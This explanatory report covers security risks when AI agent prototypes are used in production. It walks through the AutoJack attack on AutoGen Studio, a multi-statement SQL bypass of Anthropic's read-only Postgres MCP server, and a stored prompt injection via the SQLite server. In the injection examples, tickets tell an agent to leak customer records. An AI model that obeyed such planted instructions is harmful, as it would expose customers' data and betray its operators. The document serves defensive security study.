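# Security risks when research prototypes of AI agents become production tools

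## How an agent prototype comes to be used for real work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and other software carries them out. Developers first released much of the software for building agents as research prototypes, to test or demonstrate an idea, and did not promise that it was secure or that anyone would maintain it. People then came to rely on some of it for real work, with real data and passwords, regardless of its stated purpose. This de facto production use exposes the software to attackers, though it was written for conditions without them.

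In a hypothetical case, a researcher writes an agent that reads customer support tickets, looks up each customer in a database and drafts a reply. She is its only user, and she runs it on her laptop with fifty made-up customers. The program has no login, but it listens only on localhost, which means that other computers can't connect to it directly. After a successful demonstration, a colleague in the support department copies the program to a shared server. He changes one setting so that his team can reach it, and he replaces the test database with the company's real one, giving the program the password. The code is the same and still has no login, so anyone who can reach the server can now give the agent orders, and strangers write the tickets it reads.

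Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. They found 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers they examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. However, one was meant for a company's internal use and let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records, which included names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The 40.55% is therefore a poor measure of harm, but an outsider can't distinguish the harmless demonstrations from the customer database without trying the tools.

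### What an agent consists of

An agent has four parts: a model, tools, a runtime and credentials. The model takes in text and returns text, and it cannot open files or send email by itself. Tools are the functions that do such things, and each has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments it accepts. The runtime is an ordinary program that connects the model to the tools. It sends the model the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments. The runtime then executes that call and sends the result back to the model as text. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of another call. The credentials are the passwords, access keys and operating-system account that the runtime uses, and they limit what a tool call can reach.

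Most people build agents with a framework, which is a code library or visual builder for assembling them from models, prompts and tools. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes two well-known frameworks: Microsoft's AutoGen, in which several agents converse to solve a task, and LangChain, which offers a standard interface between models and tools. It also notes that several frameworks had no built-in approval step, so an agent could run arbitrary functions without a person's approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how applications connect to tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, and any application that supports the protocol can call them.

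In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) study a hobby project that people adopted within weeks. They argue that agents differ from conventional programs because the model's output is a control signal that triggers commands, and anything the model reads can alter that output. In a conventional program, the code determines what happens, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to look for mistakes in how it handles input.

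Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them. In the support example, an attacker might submit a ticket about a late parcel that also tells the assistant to look up every customer and paste the list into its reply. The model receives the researcher's instructions and the ticket in the same stream of text. Developers can train it to prioritize the researcher's instructions, but not with complete reliability. If the model complies with the ticket, it produces a well-formed call to the database tool, which the runtime cannot distinguish from a legitimate one. If one of the tools runs shell commands, prompt injection can also let the attacker run commands of their choice on someone else's machine, which is known as remote code execution.

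The model's output is therefore no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy input. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) recommends that developers always treat code run by an agent as untrusted. This precaution would have added very little protection on the researcher's laptop, since she wrote both the instructions and the tickets.

### What hardening adds

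Hardening means adding the protections a system needs under hostile conditions. It has six main elements, and researchers have reasonable grounds for leaving each one out of an experiment.

- Authentication makes callers prove who they are before the agent acts for them. A person alone at a laptop has already logged in to the laptop. The first MCP specification required no authentication even for remote servers, which Zhou and colleagues trace to the protocol's origins as a tool for local use.
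- Input checks examine what comes in and what the model asks for, for instance whether a file path stays inside the permitted folder. In an experiment the researcher writes the inputs herself, and strict checks may block the very behaviour she wants to observe.
- Isolation confines the tools to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with little access to the rest of the machine or the network. Eykholt and colleagues would also restrict outgoing connections, so that a hijacked agent cannot send data to its attacker. Sandboxes take time to build, and a spare laptop with nothing on it is a crude sandbox already.
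- Least privilege gives the agent only the access that its task needs. Early on, nobody knows what the task needs, and finding out is part of the work. Test accounts open nothing of value anyway.
- Safe defaults protect the user who changes no settings. Authors of a demonstration choose the settings that make the first run succeed, because a reader who cannot get it working in ten minutes gives up. The opposite, an insecure default, is a setting that leaves software open to attack unless the user changes it.
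- Patch delivery requires somebody who reads vulnerability reports, writes fixes and can reach the users. An experiment ends when its results are out, and years of maintenance could cost more than the experiment did.

These excuses all assume a laptop with one trusted user, harmless data and nothing that anyone would mind wiping. Those assumptions stopped being true the afternoon the colleague copied the program to a server. The six missing protections would also have backed each other up, so lacking all of them is worse than the individual gaps suggest. The missing login would have mattered less if the database account could read only one customer's records at a time, and a successful prompt injection would have achieved little in a sandbox cut off from other systems.

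### The routes into production

Installing a package often takes a single command. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) describes how this applies to MCP servers, which can run locally or on a hosting platform. A server that a user installs locally runs as a subprocess of the AI application, under the user's own identity. It can reach the user's files and environment variables, but remote machines cannot connect to it. Developers can also put a server on a commercial hosting platform such as Vercel or Hugging Face Spaces, which gives it a public address and does not itself require a login. Any stranger can then request a machine-readable list of the server's tools through the protocol and start calling them. Later versions of the MCP specification made OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an account, the framework for logging in over the web, but Padilla notes that a server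 may still omit it.

Padilla tested 414 such servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% had no OAuth. Some of these may still have required credentials, since 29% of servers in the larger survey by Zhou and colleagues used fixed keys or tokens instead. More worryingly, across 640 confirmed servers, Padilla found 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls.

Users can install add-ons the same way, with a single command. Agent "skills" are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extend what an agent can do. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces with an automated scanner, which flagged at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The scanner's precision was 86.7%, so roughly one flag in eight was probably false. Skills that included scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability.

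Prototype code also spreads through copied repositories and tutorials, which is difficult to trace or count because package download figures don't include it. Someone who copies a repository and adapts it stops receiving changes from the original, so a flaw can remain in the copy long after the authors have fixed it. The copy may also lack the warning in the original's documentation. Tutorial writers want the shortest version that runs, and readers who paste that version keep the settings that made it short.

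An organisation sometimes adopts a prototype without choosing it, because it comes as a dependency of another package. Padilla cites earlier research on npm, the JavaScript package registry, showing that one vulnerable package can expose hundreds of thousands of projects that depend on it. The effects of such a flaw inside an agent vary. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) examines 52 cases and presents a tool that runs the vulnerable and fixed versions of a package under equivalent conditions and compares the results. Some effects stayed within the underlying software, but others reached the observations that the model reads, where they could influence what the agent does next.

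Some demonstrations keep running because the team likes them, and they acquire another data source every month or so. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, instead recommends deploying in phases and expanding access and autonomy only as evaluation supports it. A demonstration that gradually becomes a working tool has no phases, so there is no obvious point at which to review it. It is unclear how many demonstrations enter service this way. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had vanished about three days later. Padilla interprets this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but it fits equally well with people properly turning off their experiments.

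### Bugs, defaults and misuse

The same leak can result from a bug, an insecure default, or use outside the software's stated purpose. If the researcher's database tool should return one customer but returns all of them when a ticket contains an oddly punctuated name, that is a bug. The code does something she did not intend, and she can fix it. If her program had accepted connections from the whole network without a login from the start, the code would be working as written, and the fault would be an insecure default. She could change it, but doing so would break the set-up of everyone who relied on it. In the original example, however, the program was safe on the laptop for which she wrote it, and her colleague moved it elsewhere. This is use outside the stated purpose, which no patch can fix. The same issue arises with AutoGen Studio, a visual agent builder that its makers labelled a research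 prototype. Such a label protects people only if adopters see it and the software is safe within the limits it sets.

The distinction matters in practice because the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose numbered entries are called CVEs, treats the three differently. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign the numbers should count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but they may decline if a default is well documented and widely known. They should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the settings. So the support agent on the shared server would probably get no entry, and a scanner that matches installed software against the catalogue would not flag it. The line is not sharp, because Zhou and colleagues did obtain a CVE number for the customer-records server, where the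 fault was a missing login. Retired software remains eligible. The rules exclude flaws that someone planted deliberately for teaching or research, but they do not exempt research prototypes.

Anyone can challenge an entry, which may then carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, for example when the supplier denies that the reported problem is a flaw. A dispute can last indefinitely, as board members discuss in the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*. Disputes are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* lists 126 disputed entries among 31,103 from 2023. Most entries also carry a severity score, usually on the ten-point CVSS scale, which describes the flaw and cannot take account of what a particular adopter has connected to the software. In April 2026, the US standards institute NIST (2026) stopped routinely adding its own score to entries that the submitting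 organisation had already scored. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The test for inclusion, set by CISA's *BOD 22-01*, is reliable evidence that attackers are actively using the flaw. Federal agencies must fix the listed flaws by a deadline. Since June 2026, a newer directive from CISA (2026) has ranked repairs by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in that catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control it gives them.

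None of these records assigns responsibility for hardening. Eykholt and colleagues tested a commercial platform on which users could build agents and publish them at a public address. Its developers thought of it as a playground and imposed few restrictions because they assumed users would add safeguards before production. The testers ran their own commands on the platform's servers, which users did not control and could not have secured. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance divides the work among developers, vendors and operators and directs its advice on secure deployment mainly to vendors and operators, but a free prototype usually has no vendor.

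When a prototype in real use leads to harm, the cause may be the prototype itself, its adopters' decisions, or the lack of anyone responsible for making it ready for real use. The prototype is the more likely cause if an attacker could have hurt even the lone user its authors had in mind. The adopters bear more of the blame if the documented use was safe and they ignored a hard-to-miss warning. In the third case, the authors left hardening to the users, the users assumed that a published package was already hardened, and nobody had the job of checking.

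## AutoGen Studio: a labelled research prototype with a route to code execution

AutoGen Studio is a visual builder for AI agents. Users open a web page on their own computer, drag models and tools onto a canvas to assemble a team of agents, then give the team a task and watch the agents exchange messages. Microsoft Research launched it in June 2024, having adapted it from a prototype its researchers had built on the AutoGen framework in October 2023. Two years after the launch, Microsoft security researchers demonstrated that a web page could use a development version of Studio to run commands on a developer's machine. The case is a good test of warning labels because Microsoft had labelled Studio a research prototype from the start.

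### A warning and an export button

Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing AutoGen Studio*, warns twice that the tool is not ready for production. In the second warning, the researchers explained that they had not focused on authentication or the other security measures a production system needs.

The same post presents deployment as a feature. Users could export a team of agents as a configuration file and load it into any Python program. They could start the team from the command line as an API, so that other applications could send it tasks. They could also package it with a Dockerfile, a recipe for a self-contained package that runs on almost any server, and host it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *AutoGen Studio* (Dibia, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the tool, recommended Docker for "large-scale deployment" on Azure or Google's or Amazon's cloud. According to the paper,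 developers in most cases would naturally want to go on to build the results into their core applications. The paper's warning that Studio was not production ready is in the ethics statement after the conclusion.

The warning and the export button are compatible if whoever exports a team of agents adds the missing protections. Microsoft recommended roughly this approach, in which developers use the underlying framework to build their own application with its own login and security features. However, many of Studio's users were not developers. Microsoft observed from online discussions that the tool was attracting a new group of users who could install it and wanted to test ideas quickly, but had limited programming skills. Someone who chose a visual builder to avoid programming is poorly placed to write a login system. Microsoft counted 154,000 downloads of an early version between January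 and May 2024, but that figure overstates the number of people, since it includes repeat and automated installations, and it doesn't show how many of them put Studio to real use.

In its documentation page *AutoGen Studio*, Microsoft called the tool a research prototype and listed some of what it lacked. Nobody had tested it rigorously against jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to ignore its restrictions. It also had no way to limit a model to data its user was allowed to see. The same page lists "Deployment" as one of the tool's four main interfaces.

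By default, Studio listened only on localhost. Microsoft's *Experimental Features* describes its login as experimental and off by default. Microsoft also published a sample Docker recipe that makes Studio accept connections on every network interface. A container needs a setting like this because nothing outside it can reach its localhost. The recipe runs Studio under an ordinary account instead of an administrator's, but it doesn't turn on the login. If someone opens the container to a network without adding protection, anyone on that network can use the agent builder without a password.

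In a GitHub discussion, *AutoGen studio login*, users asked for a way to sign in to Studio, and one reported running it on Azure behind their own sign-in system. The hosting company Railway offers a ready-made public deployment of Studio and puts a password gateway in front of it, because the tool "ships no login of its own". The chipmaker AMD's *AutoGen Studio Blueprint*, part of its enterprise AI documentation, explains how to run Studio on Kubernetes, which manages applications across a cluster of servers, and its example includes an agent that browses the web. So people did run Studio on servers, some of them carefully, but there is no good count of how many.

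### How AutoJack worked

On 18 June 2026, Microsoft published the attack, which its Defender Security Research team had named AutoJack. The attacker only had to get an agent on the same machine as Studio to open the attacker's web page, and didn't need a password.

The attack used Studio's feature for attaching MCP servers. Studio starts any MCP server that runs locally. The Studio page in the user's browser sends the request to start one to Studio's server program, on the same computer, over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time. Anyone who could open this WebSocket could start a program on the machine. Three design choices determined who could open it and what they could start.

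The first was an origin check. When a web page opens a WebSocket, the browser sends the page's origin, which is the address of the site it came from. According to Microsoft, Studio accepted only connections with a localhost origin. This is the conventional defence against a malicious site that uses a visitor's browser to reach services on the visitor's computer. If a developer opens such a site in an ordinary tab, the browser sends the site's real address and Studio refuses the connection. Microsoft argues that a browsing agent defeats the check because its browser runs on the same machine as Studio, so anything it loads inherits the identity of localhost.

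That explanation seems incomplete. A page's origin depends on where the page came from, not where the browser runs, so a page from an attacker's site should fail the check even when an agent loads it. Microsoft ran its demonstration on a single workstation, and if the malicious page was also stored there, its origin would have been localhost. Or Studio may not have applied the check to WebSockets at all, which would fit Microsoft's category for the flaw, "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets". In that case, a developer's ordinary browser could also have delivered the attack. The check clearly fails against an agent that can run code, because a script outside a browser can claim any origin.

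The second choice was to exempt WebSocket paths, including those for MCP, from Studio's optional login middleware. Middleware is a layer that inspects incoming requests before the rest of the program handles them, but this one cannot control the opening of a WebSocket as it controls ordinary web requests. The developers intended the code behind each WebSocket path to do its own check, which was reasonable, but nobody wrote the check for the MCP path.

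Studio offered three login services. Turning on any of them made ordinary requests require a login but left the MCP connection open to anyone who could reach it. A cautious user had no reason to suspect this, because Microsoft's documentation said that once login was on, all API endpoints except those for logging in would require it, and WebSocket connections would need a token.

The third choice was to take the command from the connection request. Developers normally attach a local MCP server by supplying the command that starts it, and a builder that works with any tool has to accept many different commands. This is harmless while only the developer can send one, because developers can already run whatever they like on their own computers. But Studio read the command from a parameter in the WebSocket URL and ran it without checking it against a list of permitted programs, so a request could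 start a command shell instead of an MCP server.

To test the whole chain, Microsoft's researchers used AutoGen to build a small agent that takes a web address from a user, opens the page in a browser with no visible window, and returns a summary. They then gave it a page with a short script that connected to Studio and sent a command to open the Windows calculator, a traditional harmless stand-in for malware. Within seconds of the agent loading the page, the calculator opened on the developer's desktop. Studio had started it under the developer's account, so browser restrictions on web pages did not apply to it. An attacker could have sent a different command and reached anything the developer could, which often includes source code and access keys.

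AutoJack works without prompt injection because the script runs when the browser loads the page, whether or not the model reads it. An attacker could use prompt injection to steer an agent towards the page, and Microsoft sells a filter that may catch that step, but Microsoft acknowledges that the filter does not intercept the script. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains the script, the script will run even if the model ignores every malicious instruction. Better training would not have removed the weakness, which was in the ordinary software around the model.

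### Why localhost fails as a boundary when an agent browses

Developers of local tools have often relied on localhost instead of a login. Hostile web pages in the user's own browser have always been a possible way in, and origin checks exist to block them. Ray, a framework for distributed computing, was also open to an attack through the browser. Agents make the problem worse because they open pages that nobody has looked at first, and some can also run code on the machine.

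Microsoft expects similar attacks wherever a development tool has a powerful control interface on the local machine, the interface relies on localhost or an origin check for protection, and the user runs an agent that will open arbitrary web pages on the same machine. None of these conditions is unusual on a computer used to build agents. Microsoft mainly recommends requiring a login on every such interface, including those that listen only on localhost. It also advises developers to restrict which programs the interface can start and to run the browsing agent under a separate identity, such as another user account, a container or a virtual machine.

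Web pages have also gained powers on the user's machine through commercial tools, by a slightly different route. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, reports on five flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, which the security company Forever Security published in October 2026. Each product had given its browser abilities that a normal browser would never let a website use. According to the researchers, the flaws in Codex and VS Code were still unfixed at publication. Cornelißen notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is partly advertising, but considers the technical details well documented. With AutoJack, by contrast, the dangerous ability belonged to a separate program on the same machine, so securing the agent's browser alone might not have been enough.

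AutoJack could have harmed a developer who heeded Microsoft's label and ran the affected version only on localhost, to try out a prototype. The documentation encouraged users to run their agents' code in Docker, but Studio itself started the AutoJack command, outside any container set up for that code. The fault therefore lay mainly with the prototype, not with careless adopters. Microsoft defends each of the three weaknesses as a reasonable shortcut in research-grade software. That defence is fair for each weakness separately but less convincing for the combination, because browsing was an expected use. Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the project's front page, includes a web-browsing assistant among its introductory examples.

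After the discovery, Microsoft advised users to run Studio in an isolated environment under a low-privilege account, and to put a separate login in front of all its paths. It also told them not to run Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses or executes code when untrusted content is involved. The advice is sound, but it rules out the most convenient way to test a browsing agent, which is to run everything on one computer. Users with limited programming skills would also struggle to follow some of it, and a one-line warning against production use would not lead them to any of these steps.

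### The fixes and the disputed release

The maintainers fixed the code on 11 March 2026, three months before Microsoft published the attack. Their first change stopped Studio from reading the command out of the WebSocket address. The settings now arrive in a separate request, and Studio stores them under a random identifier. The WebSocket accepts only identifiers that Studio has already issued, and each works only once. A web page can therefore no longer run a command just by opening a connection with the command attached.

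The second change removed the MCP paths from the list of exemptions, so Studio's login now covers them, but this helps only people who have turned the login on. Neither change limits which programs Studio can start, although Microsoft recommends such a limit to other developers who build on AutoGen. In another security fix on 25 March, the maintainers restricted the Python modules AutoGen would load to trusted ones, according to the dated change list in Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio*.

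Microsoft did not say how long the vulnerable code had been public. It said the exposed developers were those who built Studio from the main GitHub branch between the arrival of the MCP feature and the fix. But Microsoft's list of changes to AutoGen has no entries between 4 October 2025 and 11 March 2026, so the feature must have been in place by early October, and the vulnerable code was public for at least five months.

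Accounts also conflict over whether the code reached PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. Microsoft said the affected feature had never been in a PyPI release. To confirm this, its researchers downloaded version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and found no trace of the MCP path in any of its 55 Python files. Some press coverage repeated the assurance, including Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches AutoGen Studio Bug Chain That Allowed Arbitrary Command Execution*.

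The Hacker News downloaded two other versions of Studio from PyPI, the pre-release builds 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. In each, the MCP connection took its command directly from the request without checking who sent it. The maintainers had not withdrawn either build. They had published development builds of Studio before, including 0.4.0.dev38, which PyPI lists.

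The evidence favours The Hacker News, whose reporters inspected the builds in question, while Microsoft describes inspecting only the stable one. Microsoft's article is also inconsistent. One passage attributes the login exemption for MCP paths to "the version on PyPI", which cannot mean 0.4.2.2 if a search of that version found no such paths. The pre-release builds would explain the discrepancy.

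In practice, Microsoft's assurance holds for most users, because the standard installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for them or names an exact version. An ordinary installation was therefore never exposed to AutoJack. Anyone who had deliberately installed one of the two pre-release builds was exposed, and believing the assurance left them worse off. When The Hacker News published its findings, PyPI had no fixed build, so these users had to install the current code from GitHub.

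AutoJack was a demonstration, and neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reported any attack that used it. Microsoft's researchers found the flaw during development and reported it to the company's security response centre, and the maintainers fixed it before anyone described it publicly.

### The move to Microsoft Agent Framework

In November 2024, Microsoft (2024) directed customers building production applications to Semantic Kernel, a separate toolkit for which it offered commercial support. Customers who needed AutoGen's more advanced ways of combining agents could keep using it if they were willing to harden it themselves, with only community support.

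Companies did build on AutoGen. IBM's *What is AutoGen?* quotes a vice-president of the drug company Novo Nordisk as saying AutoGen was helping his firm develop a "production-ready" system of agents, and VentureBeat described it as the backbone of many enterprise projects. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, from October 2025, the maintainer Eric Zhu wrote that the company had been using AutoGen and Semantic Kernel in many of its "research and production systems". These statements are about the underlying framework, which engineers can build into a protected application, and are not evidence that anyone relied on Studio in the same way. Commercial support did not guarantee safety either, since Microsoft's researchers also found flaws in Semantic Kernel that allowed remote code execution.

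Zhu announced that the two projects would merge into a new one, Microsoft Agent Framework. He promised that AutoGen would keep receiving critical bug fixes and security patches, but no significant new features. On 3 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the framework and described it as ready for production. It committed to long-term support and provided tools to help AutoGen users convert their code.

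Three days later, Microsoft revised the notice on AutoGen's front page. By August 2026, the page described AutoGen as "community managed going forward" and warned that responses might be limited. It still invited contributors to submit security patches, but no longer included a promise that Microsoft would supply them. It still gave the command for installing Studio, with a warning that Studio was not a production-ready app. Around May 2026, depscope's *autogenstudio*, an automated package rating, listed about 5,100 downloads a week and called version 0.4.2.2 "safe to use", with no known vulnerabilities. The rating was correct with respect to AutoJack, but it did not mention that Studio's login was experimental and off by default.

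Agent Framework has its own browser interface, DevUI, where developers can run and monitor their agents. It remained a preview feature when the rest of the framework reached version 1.0. Microsoft describes DevUI as a sample application for local development, warns against using it in production, and says developers should build their own interface for that purpose. Like Studio, DevUI listens on localhost and makes login optional. It starts in a developer mode that gives access to deployment tools, detailed error messages and a function for reloading agents.

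DevUI is nevertheless an improvement on Studio in several respects. With login turned on, it generates an access token automatically for local use, but developers who open it to a network must supply their own. Microsoft advises against exposing DevUI to end users, but gives those who do a command that turns on login and disables the developer functions. Studio's Docker recipe had opened the tool to the network without a login. Microsoft also states that DevUI loads agents only from local folders or memory and has no capability for remote code execution.

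Even so, DevUI still runs by default as a control interface on localhost without a login, the setup that Microsoft's security researchers warned against after AutoJack. The risk depends largely on which agents a developer loads. If one of them can delete files or send email, a program that reached DevUI might be able to make it do so, even though DevUI itself offers no way to run arbitrary commands. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack. A developer can guard against it by starting DevUI with the `--auth` option.

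## Anthropic's reference MCP servers: example code that stayed in use after it was retired

AutoJack exploited a feature for attaching Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Anthropic launched MCP with a collection of reference servers for jobs such as querying a database, editing files or posting to Slack. These short working programs show other developers how to write their own servers with MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries that handle the protocol's details. On the front page of the MCP repository, the maintainers describe the servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and tell developers to add safeguards that suit their own use.

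But a reference server is also a finished tool. One command starts it, and the front page has sample settings that users can paste into Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to let Claude use the server. In April 2026, those settings still installed the Postgres server, almost eleven months after Anthropic retired it.

### How a query could end its own protection

The Postgres server connected a model to a PostgreSQL database, where a company might keep its customer orders. Its one tool took a query in SQL, the standard database language, and returned the matching rows. Anthropic described the server as read-only, so users could let an agent answer questions about their data without worrying that it would change or delete any.

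The server enforced this with a transaction, a group of database commands that take effect together or not at all. It started a read-only transaction in PostgreSQL, passed on the model's query, and then sent ROLLBACK, which ends a transaction and discards any changes. PostgreSQL blocks writes during a read-only transaction, so `SELECT 1`, which returns the number 1, would succeed, but a command to delete a table would fail.

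However, the protection lasted only as long as the transaction, and the query could end the transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) traces the problem to the database library, which accepted several statements in one string if semicolons separated them. The server passed the whole string on unchanged. Suppose the model sends the harmless request `SELECT 1; COMMIT; SELECT 2`. PostgreSQL then receives this sequence:

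```
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;   -- from the server
SELECT 1;                      -- from the model, read-only
COMMIT;                        -- from the model, ends the transaction
SELECT 2;                      -- from the model, no longer read-only
ROLLBACK;                      -- from the server, too late to matter
```

The second SELECT only reads data, but PostgreSQL would have accepted in its place a command to delete every table. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user claims to be preparing a database migration and asks the agent to run a request of this kind exactly as written.

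Datadog classifies the flaw as SQL injection, in which an attacker gets SQL past a program's restrictions. The usual defence is to fix the query in advance and let users supply only values, such as a customer's name. That wouldn't work here, because the tool existed to run whatever query the model wrote. The flaw was still a bug rather than misuse, because the server was advertised as read-only and its code didn't enforce that limit.

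Datadog's patch sent the query as a prepared statement. PostgreSQL parses a prepared statement before executing it and rejects it if it contains more than one SQL statement. `SELECT 1` works as before, while the three-part request fails before any of it runs. The patch also closed the database connection after every call. The original server reused connections, so an attacker could change a setting that affected the next user. For example, a time limit of one millisecond would have made almost every later query fail until the connection expired.

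A read-only database account would have prevented the deletions despite the flaw, and Datadog recommends using one regardless, but it would not have limited what the agent could read. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, notes that the server could not hide sensitive columns, so a model could read stored access keys and pass them to the company that runs the model. The server also did not limit how long a query ran or how many rows it returned. Pauly sells a competing product, but the server is only about 130 lines long, so these omissions are easy to verify. The omissions would hardly matter in a demonstration on test data.

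Companies' own MCP servers for databases have had similar flaws. In a review of about 300 official MCP servers, Akamai found that the one for Apache Doris checked only the first part of each query, and that the one for Apache Pinot checked only that the query began with SELECT. There is no evidence that their developers copied Anthropic's code. Still, a mistake in a reference server can be repeated in other servers, because developers study it to learn how to write their own.

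### Six months to a fix that never reached npm

Datadog's timeline, together with the package record kept by Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, gives the following history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic released the Postgres server with the flaw in it. |
| 27 November 2024 | A security researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for such reports. |
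| 4 December 2024 | Anthropic published version 0.6.2 on npm, still with the flaw. It remains the latest version. |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of the first report, reported the flaw again and supplied a patch. |
| 9 April 2025 | The engineer sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the server. Zed released a fixed version the same day. |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixed the code in its repository and archived the server. |
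| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic deprecated the server. |
| 21 August 2025 | Datadog published its findings. The npm package was still unpatched, with about 21,000 downloads a week. |

Anthropic took six months from the first report to fix the code, and the fix did not reach most users. Archiving a GitHub repository makes it read-only but does not change packages that the maintainers have already published elsewhere. Someone who ran the installation command on 30 May got the same flawed program as the day before. Anthropic could have published the corrected code as a final version, with a deprecation notice so that users would not take the new release as a sign that the package was still maintained.

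Datadog's article appeared exactly twelve weeks after the archiving. If the rate of 21,000 downloads a week held throughout, people and machines downloaded the flawed package about 250,000 times in that period. Monthly counts support this estimate. Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* listed 81,935 downloads a month in June 2025, and a later count, from about August, was 89,487. At those rates, there would be between 229,000 and 251,000 downloads in twelve weeks.

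The number of deployments is unknown and could be far smaller than the download count, which, as with AutoGen Studio, includes repeat and automated downloads. Many of the other downloads will have been for experiments on databases with nothing valuable in them. The count can also understate use, since a company may download the package once and share its copy among hundreds of employees. Docker figures are even harder to interpret. Ecosyste.ms lists about five million Docker downloads for the package, while Datadog counted about 1,000 a week for the server's own Docker image. The larger number probably covers every download of one popular image that includes the package.

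Downloads rose after the server was retired. Pauly counted 100,059 in November 2025 and 312,391 in one month the following spring. In April 2026, Socket, a company that monitors packages for security problems, listed 61,057 downloads a week on its page *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, nearly three times Datadog's figure. Anthropic had still not released a replacement by August 2026, according to a rival server's developers, whose description of their server appears in Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp*.

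According to Pauly, developers still use the package because they want to connect agents to their databases and this official-looking one is the easiest to find. It was the first search result for a Postgres MCP server, and ChatGPT recommended it. Old tutorials also link to the repository's former address, so their readers may never see the notice in the archive. npm shows a warning when someone installs a deprecated package, but AI applications normally start their MCP servers in the background, where few users would notice the warning. The sample settings also include an option that skips npm's request for confirmation.

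### A database flaw that plants instructions for a model

Anthropic archived a second database server on the same day. It could read from and write to SQLite, a small database that programs keep in an ordinary file. *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, from the security company Trend Micro, showed how an attacker could use the server to leave instructions for an agent to find later.

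Their example is a support desk that stores customers' tickets in SQLite. New tickets have the status "pending", and a filter checks them for prompt injection before anyone marks them "open". An agent with access to email then works through the open tickets. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker submits a ticket through the public web form. Its text contains a fragment of SQL that completes the ticket early and adds a second one, already marked "open". The second ticket tells the agent to email the customer file to the attacker.
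2. The SQLite server receives a single piece of SQL with the attacker's text inside it. It can't tell which part came from the customer, so it runs everything and the database stores both tickets.
3. The support agent reads the open tickets, follows the instructions in the second one and sends the file.

Trend Micro calls this stored prompt injection, by analogy with an old attack on websites in which someone saves a malicious script in a page for later visitors to load. The database flaw lets the attacker choose the ticket's status and so get the instructions past the filter. It doesn't cause the agent to follow them, because an attacker could write the same instructions in an ordinary ticket.

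The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends SQL with blanks and supplies the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Trend Micro recommends this, but it doesn't suit the server well because the query tools accept complete SQL statements from the model, according to PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server*. Trend Micro's suggested patch adds an optional field for the separate values, but a model that writes the customer's text straight into the statement would leave that field empty. An application that stores tickets from strangers would be safer with a tool that can only add a ticket.

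Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025, thirteen days after the repository was archived. Anthropic replied that the repository was an archived demonstration and the report was therefore "out of scope". That is a reasonable position on future maintenance, and Trend Micro acknowledged that Anthropic had clearly advertised the code as unsuitable for production. But the reply did not help people already running the server. PyPI marks the package as archived but still offers it for download.

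The article also says that people had forked (copied on GitHub) the SQLite server more than 5,000 times, and that many of the copies were probably in production. This overstates the evidence. GitHub counts forks of whole repositories, and the SQLite server was one folder in the repository that held all the reference servers. People may have forked the repository for any of the servers, or only for the list of community projects on its front page. Many developers also fork a repository just to propose a change. All of the copies contained the flawed code, but the count doesn't show how many people ran it.

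### The Git server, which Anthropic kept

The maintainers list thirteen archived servers, including those for GitHub, Google Drive, Slack, Postgres and SQLite. Seven remain in the main repository: Everything (a test server), Fetch, Filesystem, Git, Memory, Sequential Thinking and Time. Pauly infers that Anthropic kept the servers with no real security risk and gave up those that connect to outside systems with a user's credentials, but the Git server is a counterexample.

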